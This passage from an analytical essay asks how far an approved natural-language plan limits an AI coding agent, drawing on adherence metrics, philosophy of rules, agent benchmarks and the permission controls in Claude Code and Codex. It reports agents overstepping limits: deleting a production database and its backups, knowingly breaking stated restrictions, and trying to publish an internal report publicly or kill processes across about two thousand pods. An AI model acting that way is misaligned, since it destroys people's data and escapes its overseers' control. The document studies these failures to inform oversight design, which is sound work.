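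The matcher in the other study ignores extra actions. This makes sense in a simulated house, where an agent may have to try two countertops before it finds a mug. But suppose the plan for the server in the earlier example has two explicit steps, "Delete o1" and "Delete o2". If the agent deletes o1, then last night's backup n, then the live database d, and finally o2, the run still passes because both steps have matching actions in the right order.

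Oota and colleagues state that their matcher measures structure, not whether actions are correct. Liu and colleagues advise against treating maximum compliance as a goal, because agents sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan. Still, someone who reads that an agent "followed its plan" in 90 per cent of runs could easily take this as evidence that nothing unexpected happened in those runs. Both measures mainly check whether the agent took the planned actions, but an approver often cares more about whether it took any others.

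### Language models as judges of adherence

A language model can read a plan and a run and judge in context whether the run followed the plan, so it might detect a missing password check that a fixed rule does not. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a set of such judges, each for one aspect of an agent's work. Their plan-adherence judge, built on Claude Sonnet 4, compares the actions in a run with each planned step and gives a score from 0 to 3.

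Jia and colleagues tested the judge on 59 runs of a research agent in which experts had marked 281 errors. Annotators attributed 65 of these errors to a failure to follow the plan, and the judge caught 58 of the 65, or 89 per cent. Its precision was only 0.52. The published rates imply that it flagged about 111 of the 281 errors, including about 53 that annotators attributed to other causes. Jia and colleagues think the true precision is higher, because the experts' list was incomplete. They recommend this judge for debugging, where a person reviews every flag.

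With the two middle scores merged, the judge's overall scores agreed with human scores on 86 per cent of runs, and kappa was 0.77. Repeated judgements of the same run were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are much higher than the 0.35 between people in the ALFWorld study, but the tasks differed. The judge gave a graded score under a written rubric, and in the main comparison one person scored each run and another checked the scores. The ALFWorld annotators worked independently and gave a yes or no for the whole plan.

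Judges of single steps have also done reasonably well. In Aghzal and colleagues' web agents, a language model checks whether each subgoal's effects hold. The researchers agreed with the model on these checks in 41 of 50 cases, and with its verdict on the final result in 43 of 50. An error rate of nearly one in five per check may be acceptable in research, but the errors add up over a plan with several steps.

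Long runs are harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared three newer judges (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) with the majority verdict of three annotators on 200 cases. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about which files an agent had read and whether it had left its environment intact. They had difficulty judging whether it had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined result. Checking whether a run stayed within an approved plan poses the same problem.

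A judge also needs to know which plan to compare the run against. Jia and colleagues define adherence in terms of each "planned (or replanned)" step, and the adherence prompt of Oota and colleagues has the judge use the latest version if the agent revises its plan. This is fair to an agent that adapts to a surprise. But if an administrator approves a plan and the agent then replaces it and follows the new one closely, the judge could give full marks to a run that the administrator never approved.

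## How much a plan in words rules out

A compliance score compares a plan with a run that has already happened. An approver has to decide before the run, from the plan alone, and the plan helps to the extent that it rules out runs the approver wouldn't want. The example server has only four items, so those runs can be counted.

### Counting the runs that each reading allows

The earlier total of 65 runs lets the agent delete each item at most once and counts different orders separately. It consists of 1 run with no deletions, 4 with one, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three and another 24 with four:

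1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65

An admitted run is a run that a given reading of the plan allows. The table counts the admitted runs for five readings of "Clean up the old backups" and converts each count into bits:

bits = log₂(65 / admitted runs)

A reading worth one bit excludes half of the 65 runs, a reading worth two bits excludes three quarters, and so on.

| Reading | Arithmetic | Admitted runs | Bits |
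|---|---|---|---|
| At least one backup goes, and anything else may go too | 65 − 2 | 63 | 0.05 |
| At least one backup goes, and nothing except backups | 3 + 6 + 6 | 15 | 2.1 |
| o1 and o2 go, with nothing specified about the rest | 2 + 6 + 6 + 24 | 38 | 0.8 |
| o1 and o2 go, and all else stays unchanged | 2 | 2 | 5.0 |
| o1 goes, then o2, by one fixed method | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

The first reading excludes just two runs, the empty run and the run that deletes only the live database, d. The second allows runs that delete only backups, whether one, two or all three. The third allows runs that delete last night's backup, n, and d only if they also delete the other two backups, o1 and o2. Those two can be deleted by themselves (2 orders), with n (6 orders), with d (6 orders) or with both (24 orders).

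Only 8 of these 38 runs keep the live database, and only 8 keep last night's backup. If the plan's next step is to restore that backup on a test machine, 30 of the 38 runs make that step impossible, even though, on this reading, each of them carried out the first step.

Bits measure how much a reading excludes, not whether it excludes the right runs. The second reading is stricter than the third, but it allows the agent to delete n and keep both expired backups. If an agent counts n as old, its reading is quite definite and requires it to delete all three backups and keep the database. That reading allows 6 runs, which gives it 3.4 bits, but none of them is one of the 2 runs the administrator wants.

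The count also treats all runs as equally likely, which they aren't, and it depends on the size of the server. Let T(k) be the number of runs on a server with k items. A run is either empty or begins with one of k deletions and continues with the remaining items, so T(k) = k × T(k − 1) + 1. Ten items give 9,864,101 runs. The number that delete both o1 and o2 is

T(10) − 2 × T(9) + T(8) = 9,864,101 − 1,972,820 + 109,601 = 8,000,882

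Naming only what should go then restricts the runs by just 0.3 bits, compared with 0.8 on the small server. With the frame condition added, the plan still admits only 2 runs, and the restriction grows from 5.0 bits on the small server to 22.2. On a realistic server, nearly all of the restriction therefore comes from the frame condition, which people usually leave unsaid.

### Which reading the words carry

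In *The Background of Meaning*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that a sentence has truth conditions only given assumptions and practices that are not part of its meaning. Someone told to "cut the grass" who stabs the lawn with a knife has not carried out the order, nor has someone told to "cut the cake" who drives a lawnmower over it. Searle holds that "cut" is literal and unambiguous in both orders, and that what counts as obeying them depends on how people usually treat lawns and cakes.

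In *The Limits of Expressibility*, Recanati (2002) describes three features of these background assumptions. Every utterance depends on an indefinite number of them. Changing them changes what satisfies the utterance, so in a business that sold turf in strips, "cut the grass" could require slicing it with a blade. And a speaker can't remove the dependence by spelling the assumptions out, because the added words need assumptions of their own. An administrator who defines "old" as "past its expiry date" has settled a lot, but the agent may still have to decide whose clock to use and what to do with a backup that has no expiry date.

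Recanati contrasts this view with Jerrold Katz's principle of effability, which holds that a speaker could always replace a sentence that relies on context with one whose grammatical meaning expresses the whole message. For Katz, context mainly lets people be brief. On his view, a plan in words could be complete but long, whereas on Searle's it would always leave something unspecified. The toy server fits Katz's view, because "delete o1, then o2, and nothing else" settles every choice in the model of the server. A real server is closer to Searle's, because nobody can list everything a command might affect.

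Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related problem about rules in the *Philosophical Investigations*. A pupil has learned to add 2 repeatedly, but after 1000 writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists on having gone on in the same way. Section 201 states the resulting paradox, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action fits the rule under some interpretation. If this applied to plans, "Clean up the old backups" would admit all 65 runs and provide 0 bits of information.

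Attributing that conclusion to Wittgenstein requires qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* describes Saul Kripke's influential reading, on which no fact determines whether somebody is following a rule, and lists several philosophers who reject it. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* defends part of Kripke's reading but identifies Wittgenstein's target as the idea that understanding always requires an act of interpretation between the words and their use. People who have learned a practice usually follow the rule without interpreting it first.

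The essay also quotes a narrower point from Wittgenstein's earlier *Blue Book* that applies to testing agents. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 fits the rule of squaring, but it also fits any number of other rules. Similarly, if an agent deletes only expired backups in ten test runs, and every expired backup in those tests is more than a week old, the runs fit both "delete what has expired" and "delete what is more than a week old". The two rules give different results when the agent finds a backup that is more than a week old but hasn't expired.

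Linguists who studied practical instructions reached a similar view of how words relate to actions. *Free Adjuncts in Natural Language Instructions* (Webber and Di Eugenio, 1990) describes a project to turn written instructions into animations of people carrying them out. Each command in the game "Simon Says" is meant to produce one particular action, but most instructions work indirectly, by giving the agent beliefs that it combines with a developing plan to decide what to do. For example, one set of directions to an underground station contains the phrase "left up the hill". By itself, this tells the walker to go to the top, but the next instruction is to take the first right, so the walker should stop climbing at that turning.

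Webber and Di Eugenio also collected 97 phrases that add detail to an instruction, such as "using a coping or back saw" or "leaving the neck edge open". About half added features to the main action, including the tool, the manner, what had to remain true and which side effects to avoid. Webber and Di Eugenio do not assume a fixed list of features that a full description of an action must cover, which makes it hard to say when an instruction is complete. Di Eugenio (1993) later argued that people understand most instructions by fitting them to the goal and general plan they already have in mind, because instructions rarely match people's stored knowledge exactly.

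Webber and Di Eugenio contrast this with NOAH, a hierarchical planner from the 1970s. NOAH was meant to guide an apprentice by expressing each node of its plan as an instruction, moving down to more basic actions if the apprentice didn't understand. Its instructions came from a plan that already contained the more detailed steps, whereas a language-model agent starts with the words and has to supply the detailed steps itself.

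### The case for shared background

The looser readings in the table are arguably artificial. Most speakers already read the frame condition into "Clean up the old backups", just as they know that cutting a cake doesn't involve a mower. The background that Searle describes rules out many readings, and people who share it rarely notice. In sections 241 and 242 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein makes this kind of agreement a condition of language, requiring agreement in judgements and in "form of life" as well as in definitions. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who share such a background, so they should have picked up much of it.

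This reply seems largely right. If the background rules out every reading except the administrator's and the one in which n is also old, only 2 + 6 = 8 runs remain, and the five-word plan gives 3.0 bits instead of 0.05. Background can also allow runs that the literal words rule out. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark for requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of a request to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. The user may still want calls from emergency contacts, which the literal request would block.

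But the reply also implies that the restriction comes from the reader rather than the approved text. The plan provides the 3.0 bits only if the agent applies the same background as the administrator on this step and in this run. Whether agents do so needs to be tested by experiment.

### Agents with unstated limits

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 110 ordinary office requests in nine simulated workplaces. Each request had a legitimate purpose but left room for a harmful action. In one, a manager wants a meeting with an employee about a formal improvement plan, and the agent has to book it without revealing the subject on a calendar that the whole company can see. In others, an agent might mistake protected work for clutter. Every model attempted each task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe.

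GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7 per cent of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 per cent, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1 per cent. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that another strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these rates describe difficult cases rather than office work in general. Astra was safe every time on 27 of the 28 file tasks where the request itself didn't conflict with any limit, the category closest to the backup example. This is good evidence for the reply, but the other three models were safe every time on between 21 and 61 per cent of the same tasks, so not every capable model applies the shared background reliably.

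Astra failed at least once on 30 tasks, and Li and colleagues examined one unsafe run from each. In 15 of these runs, the agent found the relevant restriction and then broke it. In 6, it stretched an existing approval to cover something further. Only 8 of the 30 failures came from not inferring an unstated limit, so a better grasp of the background and of what people mean wouldn't have prevented most of them.

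In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an expired file or stale branches of a code repository, and wrote each request in 32 ways while keeping everything else the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect only a small test area or a shared live system. A program then compared the system before and after each run.

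How clearly the request identified its target mattered most. When it named a unique target, the agent did exactly what was intended in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which it acted. With references like "the old one", which fitted several candidates, that rate fell to 8.6 per cent, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent of runs. Vague wording about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent).

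Even a careful person couldn't have identified the right target from the vaguest requests, so the low success rate mostly reflects agents guessing instead of asking. The models were small or inexpensive, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation prompts that many products use. Across the five combinations of model and agent software, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. These percentages exclude runs in which the agent asked, declined or otherwise did nothing, so they aren't failure rates for all requests.

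Ji and colleagues also mention a 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing. The instruction didn't keep the agent there, and it deleted the production database and its backups.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests, among other cases, what happens when the target is clear but a restriction is missing. It has seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version contains all the information, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. Five models, each in four agent programs, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs that finished the task, respected its constraints, and did both.

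| Version of the request | Finished | Respected constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Huang and colleagues scored every version against the full set of constraints, including those the agent had never seen. Some of the unseen constraints would have been impossible to guess, and the tasks included tools that led outside the permitted area, so the 4.7 per cent doesn't measure carelessness. It does mean that in these tasks the stated constraint accounted for almost all of what was ruled out, and shared background for very little.

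The first column also matters to an approver. Somebody notices a missing goal because the agent usually fails to finish, but an agent missing a constraint still finishes about as often as before, and its result looks like success.

Some agents ask for clarification when they are unsure. In the study by Ji and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 per cent of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. An unstated constraint gives an agent less reason to ask, and Huang and colleagues found that agents rarely did. They estimated that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised compliance by less than 5 percentage points when constraints were ambiguous or missing.

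Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked a question on 85.6 per cent of the underspecified instructions in one test set and went ahead without asking on the rest. It correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification about 84 per cent of the time.

A developer's update can also change how a model fills gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for three writing tasks, leaving some out of each prompt. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an omitted requirement almost every time. But when one version of a model replaced another, omitted requirements were nearly twice as likely as stated ones to show a large drop in how often they were met. One update to GPT-4o, for example, made it 48 per cent less likely to write text that readers could skim. These are older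 models and the tasks involved no actions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to agents. Still, an administrator who has learned from experience what a model does when told to "clean up" may not be able to rely on that experience after an update.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of acting on a bad reading at each step, independently of the other steps. The figure is an assumption for illustration. The chance of at least one bad reading in a plan with 100 steps is then

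1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An agent that reads 99 steps in 100 correctly has about a 10 per cent chance of misreading at least one step in a 10-step plan. That is reliable by most standards, and it may be enough for someone approving a short, reversible plan. Over a long plan, though, the agent will probably misread something.

The 1 per cent error rate for single steps doesn't by itself determine the risk for the plan, because real errors may not be independent. An agent that misunderstands "old" once may misunderstand it everywhere, so errors would cluster in a few plans. If all 100 steps always went wrong together, only 1 per cent of plans would contain an error. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever went wrong in the same plan, every plan would contain exactly one error.

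A guarantee doesn't weaken in this way as more steps with the same guarantee are added. If someone has proved that no refinement of any of the 100 steps deletes d, then no run of the whole plan deletes d. The proof can still fail to apply if the description of the server is wrong.

Testing can reduce uncertainty about how often bad readings occur, but it cannot guarantee that none will. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they occur in fewer than 1 per cent of steps takes 299 independent trials with no bad readings, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Keeping the risk for a 100-step plan to about 1 per cent requires a rate of 1 in 10,000, and showing that with the same confidence takes almost 30,000 trials with no bad readings. The trials would also have to resemble later use and involve the same version of the model.

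The repeated attempts in BARC-Bench show how misleading a single good run can be. DeepSeek V4 Pro was safe at least once in five attempts on 51.8 per cent of tasks, but safe every time on only 9.1 per cent. On the remaining 42.7 per cent, the same model given the same request sometimes stayed within the limits and sometimes didn't.

### What a worded plan does exclude

A plan in words still rules out some actions. The study by Ji and colleagues indicates that a named target is the most useful part of such a plan. "Delete o1 and o2" specifies that both expired backups should be deleted, so an agent that deletes n instead of o2 has clearly failed to carry out the plan.

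Specifying an order also excludes runs. On every reading that requires both o1 and o2 to be deleted, requiring o1 to be deleted first halves the number of allowed runs, from 38 to 19 or from 2 to 1, which is exactly one bit. The order of these two deletions is unimportant, but a plan that tests last night's backup before deleting the older ones excludes a serious failure, a run that deletes the older copies and only then reveals that the newest one doesn't work.

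Readers can also notice what a plan leaves out. An administrator who sees no step for testing last night's backup can ask for one before the agent starts. Readers normally assume a plan lists everything important the agent intends to do, so from a plan that mentions only backups, they may infer that the agent won't reorganise the database. That inference depends on shared background, though, since few plans explicitly rule out extra actions.

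Finally, the approved text is a record that people can cite when they object to what the agent did. If the agent deletes d, the administrator can point out that a live database isn't an old backup, and almost everyone would agree. The objection is weaker if the agent deletes n, because the sentence can be read either way. The annotators' disagreements over household plans suggest that such borderline cases may be common. The record also helps only once someone looks at what happened, and by then the item may be gone.

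### Detail and the reviewer's time

More words can shrink the admitted set quickly. The next table reads each wording literally and gives the agent no credit for shared background.

| Wording | Words | Admitted runs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete o1 and o2. | 4 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Delete o1 and o2. Keep d. | 6 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Delete o1 and o2. Keep d and n. | 8 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Delete o1, then o2. Keep d and n. | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |

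Prohibitions rule out surprisingly many runs for their length here. "Keep d" alone leaves 16 runs, a reduction of 2.0 bits, which is more than twice the reduction from "Delete o1 and o2". The last bit in the table, by contrast, fixes an order that nobody cares about. A reviewer with limited time should therefore want the extra words to cover the items whose loss would do the most harm, rather than whatever reduces the number of runs most.

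Listing every item to keep soon becomes impractical. If a plan keeps all but two of the 1,000 items on a server, the list has 998 entries. "Keep everything else" takes three words, but, as with the frame condition, the reviewer and the agent have to agree on what it covers. This is Katz's point about context and length from the reviewer's side. A short plan is quick to read because the reader has to fill in much of what it means.

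Exact commands leave the agent nothing to interpret, but they can be harder to review. If a command deletes every file whose name starts with "backup-2026", the reviewer needs a list of the files to know which ones it will delete. Someone who could easily judge "delete the expired backups" may be unable to judge the command that replaces it. For 200 expired backups, a clear rule with an expected file count and a few named exceptions may be easier to check than 200 separate lines.

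Long instructions can also make a model less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that as prompts included more requirements, up to 19 at once, accuracy on those requirements fell by up to 19 per cent, with the smaller of their models affected most. Newer models probably do better. With everything stated, the agents in AM-Bench respected their constraints in 98.7 per cent of runs. A few well-chosen prohibitions are therefore an easy and effective precaution, but the agents still broke a fully stated constraint in the other 1.3 per cent of runs, about 37 of 2,880.

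## What approving a plan restricts in current agent products

A plan can restrict a run in two ways. The agent can take the plan into account when it chooses its actions, or the software around the agent can block actions that conflict with the plan. The experiments described so far mostly measured how well agents take plans and requests into account. Coding agents also come with many controls that can block actions, such as permission prompts, lists of forbidden commands and sandboxes (restricted environments that limit which files and networks a program can reach). Several of these agents have a plan mode that ends with a request for approval. If the approved plan determined what any of these controls blocked, it would limit the agent even when the agent misread the plan.

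### From planning to approval in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Each session runs in a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions the agent can take without asking the user. Plan mode is one of these settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session in plan mode normally goes as follows:

1. The agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Claude Code blocks any edits to the source files.
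2. Claude Code displays the plan and asks how to proceed. The user can approve it, tell the agent what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.
3. Approval ends plan mode and switches the session to another permission mode. The agent starts editing.

The block on edits prevents the agent from changing source files while the user reads the plan, even if it has misunderstood the task. Shell commands are riskier because they can do more than read. By default, if auto mode is available, a second model, the classifier, reviews them during planning. Otherwise, the user has to approve every command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

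Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits in terminal sessions where bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks, is available. The model still has an instruction to plan without editing, but if it tries to edit a file anyway, the edit goes through. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

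Approving a plan gives the agent new permissions, which depend on the option the user picks and how the session was set up. The table combines the approval options with the mode summaries in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Session | Approval option | What can then happen without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode available | Approve and use auto mode | Reading, edits in the working directory, and other actions that the classifier allows |
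| Auto mode unavailable | Approve and auto-accept edits | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the working directory, including deletion |
| Bypass mode enabled at the start | Approve and bypass permissions | Nearly everything |
| Any | Approve and review edits manually | Mostly reading |

Suppose all four items in the server example are files in the agent's working directory, and the administrator approves the plan "Clean up the old backups". If auto mode is unavailable and the administrator chooses to auto-accept edits, the agent can delete o1, o2, last night's backup n and the live database d without another prompt. It would have the same permissions if the plan had been "Correct the spelling in the manual". With manual review, the administrator would see a request to delete n and could refuse it, but that protection would come from the request rather than the plan.

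Users can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next permission mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan. A user who wants to leave plan mode without approving the plan has to press Escape first.

### Permissions that a plan could request in words

For a time, plans in Claude Code could affect permissions more directly. The agent leaves plan mode by calling a tool named ExitPlanMode, and Anthropic's developer reference lists an optional field for this call, allowedPrompts. Before version 2.1.205, the agent could use this field to request permission for the shell commands needed to carry out the plan. Each request named the shell tool, Bash, and described the commands in free text. Claude Code still accepts the field so that older programs and transcripts remain valid, but now ignores it. *Claude Code v2.1.204 to v2.1.205 Major Updates* (Ishikawa,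 2026) dates the change to 8 July 2026.

Under the old arrangement, a plan for the server could have requested permission to "delete expired backups". Something would have had to judge whether a command matched that description, and a command that deletes n raises the same question as the plan. The reference doesn't explain how Claude Code matched such descriptions to commands or why Anthropic dropped the feature.

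Permission rules in Claude Code use pattern matching instead. An allow rule for `npm test` lets the agent run that command without asking, and an ask rule for `git push *` makes Claude Code ask for approval before running any command that starts with `git push`. A program can apply these rules without interpreting anyone's intent. They can still be much broader than they look. A rule that allows any command starting with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. Claude Code therefore suspends such rules in auto mode.

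Anthropic distinguishes permission rules, which Claude Code enforces, from instructions in a prompt or the project's instruction file, which affect what the model tries to do but "don't change what Claude Code allows". An approved plan seems to work like these instructions. It can strongly influence the agent, but its wording doesn't add or remove permissions.

### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also separates planning from permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that usually limits the agent to the current workspace, with network access off by default. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user.

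According to *Planning Mode in Practice* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide from outside OpenAI, Codex can read files, search the code and ask questions during planning, but it doesn't modify files or run commands that change anything before the user approves. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* lists the plan command under workflows, and the sandbox and approval policy under a separate security heading. A code change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex software, lets users choose how much reasoning the model should do before Codex switches to its default mode and implements the plan. This indirect evidence suggests that accepting a plan changes how Codex works on the task but leaves the sandbox and approval policy as the user had set them.

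Codex can also use a second agent to review actions that the main agent tries to take outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's post on this feature, the reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It could well detect that an action is unrelated to the task. But it checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and deleting n doesn't cross that boundary if o1, o2, n and d are all in the workspace.

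According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the company's desktop agent can't write files in plan mode and can run only read-only commands and database queries. In agent mode, it has the full shell and can execute every kind of SQL statement, including those that change or delete data. So if a user approves a plan to add one column to a table and then lets the agent switch to agent mode, the agent can technically also delete the table.

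With Google's command-line agent, the user refines a strategy in conversation and then switches to a mode that allows edits. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* also describes a tool that lets the agent pause to ask about goals or missing information, such as the location of a configuration file. This addresses a weakness in several of the experiments above, where agents guessed instead of asking. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and advises against it for renames and obvious bug fixes. This advice is sensible because the conversation before approval can settle what the user wants, but it also means that users are most likely to rely on approved plans for tasks that are hard to describe exactly.

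### Limits that apply whatever the plan contains

After approval, an action in Claude Code's auto mode goes through a fixed series of checks. Leaving out some exceptions, Anthropic gives the order as follows:

1. If the action matches one of the user's permission rules, that rule decides whether Claude Code allows it, blocks it or asks.
2. Claude Code allows reading, and file edits in the working directory, except edits to a set of protected files.
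3. The classifier reviews everything else.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way.

None of these checks compares the action with the approved plan. The classifier comes closest because it blocks actions that go beyond what the user requested. When Claude Code sends the classifier an action to review, it includes the user's messages, most earlier tool calls and the project's instruction file. It leaves out tool results so that hostile text in a file or on a web page can't influence the classifier directly. The plan's text may be among the earlier tool calls, but it has no special status there.

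The classifier's default rules are often stricter than a plan written in words. They stop the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, and from deleting other stored resources that the user didn't name. They also block a recursive deletion if its target is a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. So in auto mode, the classifier should stop the agent from deleting n, o1 or o2.

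A user can lift many of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite the history of a shared code repository, because it doesn't name the branch. By this standard, "Clean up the old backups" isn't enough either, because it doesn't identify any file. Ji and colleagues' finding that agents did much better with a named target supports this requirement. But the documentation describes such approvals as messages from the user, while a plan is usually text that the agent wrote and the user accepted by choosing an option. An administrator who wants o1 and o2 deleted would do better to type their names in a message than to rely on a plan that mentions them.

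Prohibitions work similarly. If the administrator writes "Don't delete n", the classifier treats this as a reason to block matching actions, even ones that its default rules would allow. The agent can't lift the prohibition by deciding that some condition has been met. But Claude Code doesn't store the prohibition as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so the prohibition may be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to add a deny rule.

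The next table compares the main limits in Claude Code.

| Limit | What it restricts | Effect of approving a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Which actions require a prompt | Changes to the mode the user picks |
| Deny rule | Tools or commands that match a pattern | None |
| Critical-path check | Deletion of directories such as the home directory | None on which directories it covers |
| Sandbox | Files and networks that commands can reach | None |
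| Classifier | Actions that exceed the request or fall into a blocked category | Reviews the implementation if the user picks auto mode |

Deny rules apply even in bypass mode, and a sandbox works even if the model has misunderstood the task. Both are much more dependable than a sentence in a plan, but they can't easily express what the sentence means. The critical-path check looks for two deletion commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, so another program can delete the same directory. A sandboxed command can still delete the whole working directory. The administrator could protect d by putting it where the agent can't write, which would be a good idea with or without a plan. No setting in the table expresses "delete only the backups that are old". To enforce that, somebody would have to turn the sentence into a specification that a monitor can check.

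### Comparing the finished work with the plan

People can also compare the result with the plan once the agent has finished. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, part of a course for engineering teams, advises saving the approved plan as a file next to the code. The engineer and the agent should revise the plan until someone who hasn't seen their conversation could implement it. When the agent submits its changes, reviewers check them against the file.

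The course's sample plan is for a page where customers can see the status of an insurance claim. It lists three files that will change, gives the order of work in three steps, notes that an existing service accepts only 50 requests per second, and names the tests that should pass. Some of this is easy to check. A program can compare the listed files with those that changed, and a reviewer would notice a fourth file. Checking the step "Add the status endpoint behind existing auth" takes more judgement, because many implementations could satisfy it.

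When the implementation departs from the plan, the course recommends updating the plan file in the same commit. It also suggests that teams consider a hook, a small program that runs automatically, to keep the plan and code consistent. These updates keep the file accurate for later readers, but they also mean the final plan can match the final code even where the agent did something nobody had approved. A reviewer therefore has to look up the version the engineer accepted, which is possible because the course has teams log each revision and who accepted the plan.

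For code, a check at this stage is often early enough, because the changes don't reach the product until someone merges them. But the check covers only what ends up in the repository, so a deleted backup or a message sent to a customer wouldn't appear in the list of changed files.

### How carefully people review plans and actions

All of these products rely on the person who approves a plan to notice a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, CHI 2025) studied how people work with such plans. Its 248 participants used a language-model assistant for six simulated everyday tasks with different levels of risk, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The assistant wrote a plan and then executed it step by step, and the study varied how much users took part in each stage. The assistant worked well when it had a good plan and users got involved in the execution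 where necessary. But a plan that merely seemed plausible could easily lead people to trust the assistant when they shouldn't have, so they still needed to pay attention during execution after reading the plan.

Claude Code users seem to read plans before approving them. According to Anthropic's August post, they reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to permit a single action. A rejection may just mean that the user wanted a different design, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans users catch. The 97 per cent approval rate for single actions doesn't prove carelessness either, since most of those requests are probably for harmless, routine commands.

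An experiment in the same post is better evidence about single actions. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

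Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with people approving requests out of habit. The experiment didn't put a dangerous step into a plan, so it does not measure how often a reviewer would catch one.

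Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose the mode and may have used different modes for different kinds of work. A language model graded the harm.

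These figures suggest that people think hardest about the plan, when they can't yet see the commands the agent will run. By the time a specific command appears in a prompt, they have often stopped looking closely. Asking them to approve more commands probably wouldn't help much, since their performance fell as they saw more prompts.

### Actions that went beyond the request

Anthropic describes three cases from its own use of Claude Code in which the agent attempted something risky. Auto mode stopped the action each time, so none caused harm. Anthropic chose these short accounts to illustrate a product and doesn't say whether anyone had approved a plan, but they illustrate how an agent can choose a drastic way to carry out an ordinary task.

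In one case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If the request was simply to share the report, its wording covered what Claude did, and the plan step "Share the report" would have covered it too. Most employees would have understood that the report had to stay inside the company, but they would have inferred this from the context rather than the wording.

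In another case, during a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so readers can't tell whether the request was loosely worded or Claude ignored it.

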